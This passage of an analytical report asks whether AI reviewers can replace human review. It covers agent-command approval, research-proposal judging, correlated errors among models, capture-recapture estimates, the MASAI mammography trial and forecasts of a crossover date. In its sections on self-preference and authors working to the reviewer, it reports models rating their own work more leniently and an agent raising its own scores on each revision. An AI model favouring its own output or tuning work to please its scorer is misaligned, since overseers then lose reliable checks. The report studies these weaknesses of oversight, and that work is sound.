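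Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. People who keep manual approval may also be doing riskier work.

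### Choosing between research proposals

A command usually has an effect that somebody can observe. A research proposal has nothing to observe yet, so tests of AI reviewers have relied mostly on expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. They built the test in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
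2. Ten researchers shared the reviewing, with four assigned to each question. They scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated a human baseline from the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. These scores agreed with the answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance.

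With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

Part of the problem seems to be that models favor proposals that better answer their question, even though the instructions said not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far worse than guessing. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

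### How far expert labels can serve as truth

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% was measured after discussion, on pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear favourite. Funders often face closer choices, where the experts may be little better than the models. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

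Even good labels contain some errors, which limit the score a model can get. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers make mistakes equally often and independently. They will agree 77% of the time if each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the test, and Fable 5's 60% would mean it was right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, errors in the labels can't explain why Fable 5 did worse than the researchers.

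The assumption of independence is weak because all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share some mistaken beliefs. A model that rejected one of those beliefs would lose marks for being right. Using past human reviews as the answer key has the same problem.

The recorded discussions help show which disagreements have a right answer. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to ignorance of earlier work, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, which an experiment could settle. But 21% came from researchers giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease, and no experiment can determine the correct weights.

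Labels from finished papers have a different weakness, which is that a good plan can get a low score if the researchers carried it out badly. *SoundnessBench* (2026) labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals using the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the completed work, so experts relabelled some of the proposals without seeing the results. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, caught 5.4% of the proposals that the experts labelled unsound and rejected none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The model is old, but a change this large from the prompt alone is a reason to distrust any single recall figure.

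### Models that prefer their own work

All the proposals in *TASTE* came from the same model, so the test can't show whether an AI reviewer would favour its own proposal over a person's. Work at Epoch AI suggests it might. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced a set of the group's regular tasks, including planning research projects, which the group grades by the standards it applies to staff. A follow-up with six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none met that standard and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

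This bias doesn't seem to be fading. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. Of these, 22 had largely disappeared and only three had grown stronger, including models' preference for their own output when judging. An older finding, that models prefer AI-written abstracts to human ones, had reversed. The remaining bias may therefore be more towards a model's own output than towards AI writing in general.

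A research group would risk this bias if it let one model both write proposals and choose among them. Using a different company's model as the judge might help, though models from different companies also share some errors. The tools for approving agents' actions carry a similar risk, because Codex reviews Codex and Claude reviews Claude. Anthropic partly guards against it by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations.

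### Judgement with a quick check

Models look much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments to solve an AI research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 was compared with the best human expert attempt on each of eight tasks, made under the same conditions. The experts used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

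This result is hard to compare directly with *TASTE* because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested, and designing your own experiments is a different task from reviewing someone else's plan. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. A model with poor initial judgement can recover if it learns from each result, whereas a reviewer in *TASTE* gets no results to learn from.

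What separates these tasks is whether anyone can confirm a failure, and how soon:

| Work under review | What would confirm a failure | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code change | A failing test | Often minutes |
| Agent's command | Damage, or the user's objection | Seconds to months |
| Experiment with a numerical score | A poor score | Hours or days |
| Safety research proposal | Disappointing results, if people agree on what would count | Months or years |

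Agents' commands are closer to code than to research proposals, because a team can often run a suspicious command in a disposable copy of the system and see what it destroys. This test can't show whether the user wanted those things destroyed, but the team can ask the user the same day.

Checking research proposals this way is expensive. The human-written proposals that served as examples for *TASTE* assume four months of work by one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. If the AI-written ones need as much, carrying out all 50 in the final test would take between 17 and 33 person-years and up to $3 million of computing. It would be cheaper to start by carrying out a few pairs on which the researchers and the best model disagree about whether a technique will work.

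## Errors that a better average score can hide

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of the failures in a team's work and the human reviewers miss 40%. The AI is the better reviewer, but how many more failures the team would miss without the human reviewers depends on how many failures both miss.

### How to calculate joint misses

If the AI's misses and the human's are independent, both will overlook 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of the failures. But a failure that one reviewer misses is often hard for the other to spot as well. The correlation between their misses measures this tendency. It is 0 when the misses are independent and rises as they coincide more often. The formula for joint misses follows from the definition of correlation:

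1. Give each failure a score of 1 if the AI misses it and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the AI's miss rate, *a*. Do the same for the human, whose miss rate is *h*.
2. The covariance of the two scores is *J* − *ah*, where *J* is the share of failures that both miss and *ah* is the share they would both miss by chance.
3. The standard deviation of the AI's scores is √(*a*(1 − *a*)), and that of the human's is √(*h*(1 − *h*)).
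4. The correlation, *r*, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

*J* = *ah* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *h*(1 − *h*))

If one reviewer misses 20% of failures and another misses 40%, both will miss 8% of failures if their misses are independent. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 9.8 percentage points, which raises the share both miss to about 17.8%.

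| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by both | 8% | about 18% |
| Missed if the AI reviews alone | 20% | 20% |
| Extra escapes per 1,000 failures without the human | 120 | 22 |
| Share of the AI's misses that the human catches | 60% | 11% |

The human reviewer is equally skilled in both columns but is worth more than five times as much in the first.

Misses can be correlated even if the two reviewers work in completely different ways. Suppose half the failures are easy and half are hard. The AI misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, while the human misses 10% and 70%, so their overall miss rates are 20% and 40%. If their misses are independent within each half, 14% of all failures are missed by both reviewers, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.3. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example from breast screening,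 where lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

Usability inspection, in which people look for parts of an interface that would confuse its users, provides a real example of a better reviewer that would make a poor replacement. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors found 56.7% of the known problems, while ChatGPT and Gemini together found 70.1%. The published figures imply 127 known problems, of which the inspectors alone found 38, the AI tools alone found 55, and both found 34. Using only the AI tools would therefore miss 30% of the known problems, even though they found more problems overall than the inspectors did.

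But a second reviewer has to be reasonably good as well as independent. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, although the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's works out at only about 0.09, the testers caught so few commands that adding their reviews to auto mode's barely helped.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap on a larger scale, using 3,957 questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three paid raters got 62.5% right by plurality vote, and Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The raters and Claude were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was about 0.41, so the 0.5 in the table is plausible.

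A team may know that either the human or the AI is right without knowing which. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI's in 260 set-ups. On average, the best rule in each set-up did slightly worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. A code review team has the easier option of investigating every flag from either side, but it then has to deal with both sets of false alarms.

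### Estimating the failures nobody found

The formula needs a complete answer key, which real work doesn't have. Capture-recapture, the fish-counting method described earlier, needs only three counts: the AI's findings, the human reviewers' findings and the findings common to both. A team can add up these counts over many pieces of work (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, 2017).

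Suppose the AI finds 60 failures and the human reviewers find 40, with 20 found by both. The human reviewers therefore found one third of the AI's 60. If they also found one third of the failures the AI missed, their 40 findings are one third of the total, which is 3 × 40 = 120. Together, the AI and the human reviewers found 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different failures, which leaves an estimated 40 that neither found.

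Now suppose the work also contains 80 failures that neither side can detect, perhaps because they depend on a requirement nobody wrote down. The three counts and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 200, with 120 unseen. Ordinary correlation between the two sides' misses also makes the estimate too low. With the miss rates from the earlier table and a correlation of 0.5, both sides would miss 178 of the same 1,000 failures, but the method would estimate about eight.

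Capture-recapture can greatly underestimate how many errors reviewers missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one pair of reviews, the first found 56 errors and the second found 64, with 35 found by both. From that overlap, capture-recapture estimates a total of about 102 errors, 17 of them missed by both reviews. The actual number missed was 65.

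Long before AI review, software teams used capture-recapture estimates to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that they needed at least four inspectors for a usable estimate. Having four AI reviewers wouldn't serve the purpose of that minimum if they all overlooked the same things. A high estimate of unseen failures is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one may only mean that the reviewers are alike.

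### Models that make the same mistakes

Two papers from 2025 found that different models often overlook the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

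Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was more accurate. This happens because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it.

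These were mostly older models answering exam-style questions, but newer tests have found similar overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors, *r*, was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

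In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They measured how different the models' ordinary writing was, then counted shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The pairs whose writing differed most still shared failures more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

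It is less clear that errors become more alike as models improve. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests.

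### When one model writes and reviews the work

AI products often review their own code. The blog post *AI Reviews AI* summarises a study of GitHub pull requests that AI agents wrote between January 2024 and April 2026. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, while a different AI product reviewed it in 45,269.

A model may judge its own work too leniently, as in Epoch AI's tests. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own code patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. But the evidence is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own output and nine favoured the other model's. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no bias when a program can check whether a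 correction is right.

Hiding who wrote the work should reduce favouritism of this kind, but it can't fix a misunderstanding that the writer and reviewer share. A model that misreads a requirement when writing code may well misread it again when reviewing that code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself.

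Song's experiment suggests that a review by a different model can find more additional errors than a second review by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30 pieces of work. One review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second review by Claude raised the total to 64, while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85.

Part of this gain came from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair was one of the best of several pairings, and a program determined which errors each review had found, with nobody checking it by hand. Opus wrote the work but was not always a poor judge of it. On code, its combined score for precision and recall was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's.

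People can still notice things that AI reviewers miss in AI-written work. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, people and AI tools reviewed the same AI-written instruction files in 139 cases, and in 109 of them (78%) a person raised a concern that the AI had missed.

### Severe failures among many small catches

Recall counts every failure equally. Suppose a team's work has 90 minor failures that each waste an hour if reviewers miss them, and 10 severe ones that each waste 100 hours.

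| | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor failures caught, out of 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Severe failures caught, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Recall | 53% | 77% |
| Cost of the failures missed | 245 hours | 518 hours |

The AI catches many more failures, but switching to it would more than double the losses. Weighting each failure by the loss it causes would reveal this. But with only ten severe failures, the difference between catching eight and catching five could easily be due to chance. A test therefore needs to include far more severe failures than a typical sample of work would.

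In a now-dated test, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tried GitHub's AI reviewer on programs that contained known security flaws. The reviewer read 878 files of one program without commenting, and its only comments on two others were about spelling.

AI reviews can also draw human attention away from severe failures. Yang and colleagues say that in the controlled study with expert developers, the AI-written reviews redirected the experts' attention, and only the number of minor problems they found rose.

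The evidence is mixed. Wu's AI reviewers did best on the major concerns, so weighting concerns by severity might raise an AI reviewer's score. But someone other than the AI should assign the weights. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other companies labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they also gave those labels to 55% of their false alarms.

### Missing parts and wrong goals

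Omissions leave no text for a reviewer to flag, as with the deleted passages in Litvak's psychology papers. In Song's experiment, the models in the main comparison found 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the missing functions. Having the original request didn't help much. GPT-5.4 found 21% with it, and Opus found 19% without it. The requests may not have mentioned the missing parts.

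*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested four older models on 15 cases in which part of the required logic was missing. The best model caught 53% of the cases and the worst caught 7%. When the researchers named the missing item, all four models caught every case. The models could recognise an omission but often didn't check for it, so a checklist might help a lot if someone knows what to put on it.

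Wrong goals are even harder to catch. Code can do exactly what was requested when the request itself was a mistake, and noticing that takes knowledge of the users or the business. The closest evidence comes from the instruction files, where the AI reviewers raised very few of the human reviewers' objections that a rule shouldn't exist.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, assuming that AI can't detect some types of error. Even if the AI found every error of the other types, AI-only review would meet the target in 21 jurisdictions, compared with 27 for a combination of AI and ordinary review.

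### Authors who work to the reviewer

An AI reviewer's recall can fall after a team adopts it, even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 failures in a test. Authors then start running it before they submit their work and fix whatever it flags. The 20 remaining failures are the ones it missed, so the official review by the same AI will catch few of them, though it may find some because its reviews vary between runs. The submitted work is better than before, but a clean official review now provides almost no new information.

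Tests written in advance have a similar limit. Shen and colleagues found that, of 14,446 AI-written patches that passed a popular benchmark's tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed stricter tests. This shows that a lot can be wrong with work that has passed its tests, although some of the stricter tests require more than the bug reports did. It doesn't show that the agents exploited the weaker tests.

The risk is greater when an author revises until the reviewer approves the work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents wrote 117 papers, scoring their own work at each stage and revising it if the score was too low. Every time Claude Code revised its research ideas, it gave them a higher score, by an average of 2.1 points. The higher scores could reflect better ideas or just ideas that suited the scorer. The average scores from the strictest and most lenient AI reviewers of the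 finished papers differed by 2.8 points, so a paper's chance of passing depended heavily on which one reviewed it.

A direct test would compare a reviewer's recall on work from before authors had access to the reviewer with its recall on work from several months afterwards, using failures that other methods had found.

### Trust in a clean report and loss of skill

The formula for joint misses holds only if the human reviewer works as before. But people who see the AI's answer first may stop looking for what it missed. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a survey respondent worried that reviewers would assume "the bot would have written it" if there were another issue.

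Shi and colleagues found that raters without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, while raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. Another kind of help, in which Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect. It also raised the raters' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, so a team that looked only at the average would have considered it a success. The researchers didn't randomly assign raters to the different kinds of help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

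One way to protect human reviewers' independence is to ask for their judgement before showing them the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, and also testing giving people the evidence without the AI's verdict. Both take more of the reviewer's time than approving a clean report does.

Human reviewers might also lose skill over a longer period. Many programmers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) see review as a skill that people keep up through practice, and expect full automation to erode it. Some think that reviewing AI-written code with AI's help makes people better at spotting subtle bugs. Nobody in the discussion had measured reviewers' skill over time.

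If human reviewers lose skill, an AI reviewer could overtake them without catching any more failures than before. A team can guard against this by testing its human reviewers on comparable sets of planted errors every year and keeping the first year's score as a fixed baseline.

### How far people and different models are independent

Human reviewers have shared blind spots too. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous specification the same way. A second human reviewer therefore doesn't give a team fully independent reviews either.

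Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentence pairs are worth between four and six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the answer key was the majority label from 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer. The comparison therefore probably overstates the human panel's advantage.

Using different models makes errors somewhat more independent. When Nogueira and colleagues had groups of five programs vote on each answer, groups from mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges for online shopping data, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges came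 from different companies. A team should measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own work before counting them as separate reviewers.

Rewording the prompt does very little. Kohli's nine judges counted for about 2.2 independent votes however the question was phrased, and asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. Nogueira and colleagues also found that prompts hardly affected which tests a program failed. Adding information to the prompt can make more difference, as the test with 15 omissions showed. Telling one reviewer to look for security flaws and another for missing requirements may therefore be more useful than giving both the same task in different words.

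Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, and only a few studies count the failures that people and AI both miss in the same piece of work. In the most direct comparison of a second model with a human reviewer, again from Shi and colleagues, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, against 0.41 between human and model errors. If someone always picked the right answer whenever either source had it, the two models together would score 74.9%, while a model and a group of human raters would score between 78.1% and 79.1%. On those tasks, a second model would cost less than the human raters but would leave more errors that neither source could correct.

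## Milestones for the crossover and how to forecast its date

A series of results, each harder to achieve than the last, could make a convincing case that AI reviewers catch more failures than human reviewers. No single study can show this, because every kind of test leaves something out. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and whoever runs the tests should commit to them before seeing any results.

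| Milestone | Threshold | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI beats paid experts on planted errors | Recall at least 10 points higher on 300 or more errors, with no more false alarms on sound work | The lead disappears when the experts know what kinds of error to look for |
| AI wins on a pooled answer key that judges check blind | Higher recall and no lower precision | The experts find more of the confirmed failures, or the AI leads only on minor ones |
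| AI wins on replays of past reviews | Higher recall on human catches and human misses combined, in their real proportions, with no more false alarms | The AI misses more of the human catches than it adds |
| Removing human review at random does no harm | After at least a year, the data rule out a rise of more than 20% in escaped failures | Escaped failures clearly rise in the group without human review |
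| The same holds for severe failures and newer work | The 20% limit holds for severe failures alone, and again for work by models newer than the reviewer | Severe failures rise while the total stays flat, or the result doesn't repeat |

A pooled key uses real work, so it doesn't depend on planted errors resembling natural ones. Replays add failures that were discovered only later. Removing human review at random tests the whole process, including how authors and the remaining reviewers change their behaviour.

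Replays need both failures that human reviewers caught and failures they missed, because using only one kind fixes the human score at 100% or zero. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a back-test in which the company's AI reviewer caught about one in three of the bugs that had led to incidents on its claude.ai site. Human reviewers scored zero on those bugs because the test included only bugs they had missed. Suppose human reviewers catch 60 of every 100 failures. An AI that catches a third of the 40 they miss finds about 13, so it must also catch at least 47 of the other 60 (78%) to match them.

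The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. At those rates, it would catch more bugs than human reviewers who find less than about 76% of the bugs that eventually come to light. Most people in the experiments on planted bugs found a smaller share than that. But the AI could make five comments per task, so a fair test would also have to compare false alarms.

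A model may also have seen an old failure, or its fix, in training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on AI forecasters, gives a similar problem as one reason to doubt several claims that AI matches the best human forecasters: the AI was tested on questions whose answers were already known. In one back-test of 177 questions, the AI's average error was lower than the human crowd's only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to the AI's forecasts but not to the crowd's.

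### A trial that counted what screening missed

A randomised trial in breast cancer screening has already followed up the reviewers' misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, MASAI, which ran in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and helped the radiologists spot cancers. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

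The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if the data ruled out a rise of more than 20% in that rate. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

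| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its limit, because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. It didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1. If the two observed rates had been equal, a trial of the same precision would have had an interval of about 0.74 to 1.35 and failed.

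Recall rose much more clearly than interval cancers fell. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing slowly enough that the next screening round would have found them. A software team would see the same pattern if most of the extra bugs its AI reviewer caught were ones no user would have run into for years.

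MASAI is strong evidence about replacing the second human reader with AI for most mammograms, but not about using AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

It also took a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. This was enough to show that detection hadn't dropped, but not that it had improved. The interval cancer results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

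Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Like any retrospective test limited to cases that humans missed, the study couldn't show how many cancers the AI would have missed that radiologists caught, or what radiologists would do with its advice.

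Better scores on failures that were already caught don't guarantee fewer escapes either. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of the AI system that MASAI used. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the share given that score was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. Someone who tracked only the cancers found by screening would have expected fewer escaped failures, but the interval-cancer results give no reason to expect that.

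Many escaped failures may also be impossible to catch at review. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms from 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If that share applies elsewhere, a 20% rise in all interval cancers could mean a rise of about 64% in the ones a reader could have caught. A trial of code review should therefore have judges, blinded to which group a change was in, decide whether each escaped bug was visible at the time, and should count the visible ones separately.

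### Why software and moderation have no equivalent

Sweden invites women back for screening within about two years, whatever the first reading found. Merged code has no scheduled second review. People usually discover a bug when it causes trouble or when they look for it, and developers then have to trace it to the change that introduced it.

Code changes also affect one another. If a change from the AI-only group breaks something in a change from the other group, the failure may count against the wrong group. Assigning whole projects instead of single changes would reduce this problem, but it would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

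Sample size is an even bigger obstacle here than in the trial of low-risk changes proposed earlier. To have a good chance of ruling out a 20% rise when there is no difference, each group needs about 470 escaped failures, or about 280,000 changes at Meta's revert rate. Most companies would have to pool their data with others.

Moderation has no equivalent of the biopsy that confirms a cancer, but platforms could test AI review without waiting years for a result. They could randomly assign posts to AI-only or combined review, then have a panel label a random sample of the posts left up and taken down, without knowing which group each post was in. The more the panelists disagreed, the larger a difference would have to be for the trial to detect it. Platforms already have the posts and staff to run this trial, so the main obstacle is probably that they have little reason to publish the results.

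### How to extrapolate from a rising score

Until such trials exist, forecasters have to work from leading indicators, such as recall on a fixed test at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose an AI reviewer's recall rises from 50% to 70% in 12 months. A straight line through those points reaches 110% by month 36, which is impossible. Extrapolating on a log-odds scale avoids this:

1. Convert recall to odds, meaning failures caught for each one missed. Recall of 50% is odds of 1, and 70% is odds of 70/30, or about 2.33.
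2. Take the natural logarithm. The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.847 in 12 months, or about 0.0706 a month.
3. Convert the human baseline in the same way and divide by the monthly rise. For a baseline of 80%, the odds are 4 and the log-odds are 1.386, so the AI gets there after 1.386 / 0.0706, or about 20 months.

| Human baseline | Odds | Log-odds | When the AI matches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
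| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | Month 12 (already matched) |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | About month 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | About month 31 |

The AI and its rate of progress are the same in every row, but the crossover date varies by 19 months. If a typical reviewer in a hurry catches 70% and a specialist with two days catches 90%, two people can both be right when one says AI has already overtaken human reviewers and the other says the crossover is more than a year and a half away.

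A trend based on two measurements is very uncertain. On a test with 300 errors, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about five points either way. If the true figure is 75%, the AI reaches the 80% baseline at about month 15. If it is 65%, the AI does so at about month 27. The first score also has a margin of error, so the real range of dates is wider.

A trend fitted to more models is steadier, but a single release can still depart from it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find one, so even this well-founded trend is weak evidence about review ability.

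The software around a model also affects how well it performs. In a forecasting tournament in autumn 2025, the best custom software improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the models, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The gap between OpenAIReview and a single prompt to the same model suggests that such software also helps with review. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean a plain model, the best available product, or whatever a typical team has installed.

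Some scores don't rise with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.5 on PeerReview Bench, for example, so its scores can't be extrapolated to a crossover date.

### When the trend stops meaning the same thing

Models quickly saturate benchmarks, scoring so high that the benchmarks can't distinguish a good model from a better one. *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a benchmark based on published papers, to nearly all of them in 15 months. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

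Errors in the answer key can lower the maximum score. If 5% of the listed failures aren't real or can't be found, even a perfect reviewer scores 95%. Dividing every score by 0.95 before taking the log-odds corrects for this. The closer the baseline is to the maximum, the more the forecast depends on the quality of the key. In the example above, the correction hardly affects the date for the 80% baseline but moves the date for the 90% baseline from month 31 to month 36.

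When researchers replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one, every score falls, even though no reviewer has become worse. They can make scores on the two tests comparable by running some older models on both. The human reviewers also have to take the new test, since their old score no longer provides a baseline.

Larger budgets can also raise scores. After Mythos Preview came out, 21 organisations recorded 262% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in May 2026 than in their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Forecasts should use a trend measured at a constant cost per review, including the cost of the time people spend on false alarms.

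The work under review is changing too. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. OpenAI's reviewer had lower recall on code from its own Codex than on human code, so recall in real use could stall while recall on a fixed set of human-written changes keeps rising. If harder work cut the AI's odds of catching a failure by 30% a year and left human reviewers unaffected, the AI in the example would match the 80% baseline at about month 34 instead of month 20. If it reduced the human reviewers' odds by the same proportion, the date wouldn't move. A forecast therefore needs to extrapolate the gap between AI and human reviewers, with both tested on recent work each time.

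*When AI builds itself* describes an overall plateau in AI progress as possible but unlikely. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that view. A sensible forecast would allow some probability that the crossover never happens for the strictest baselines.

### An early declaration in machine translation

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated news as well as professional translators did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, which was standard practice in the field. The researchers published their data so that others could check it.

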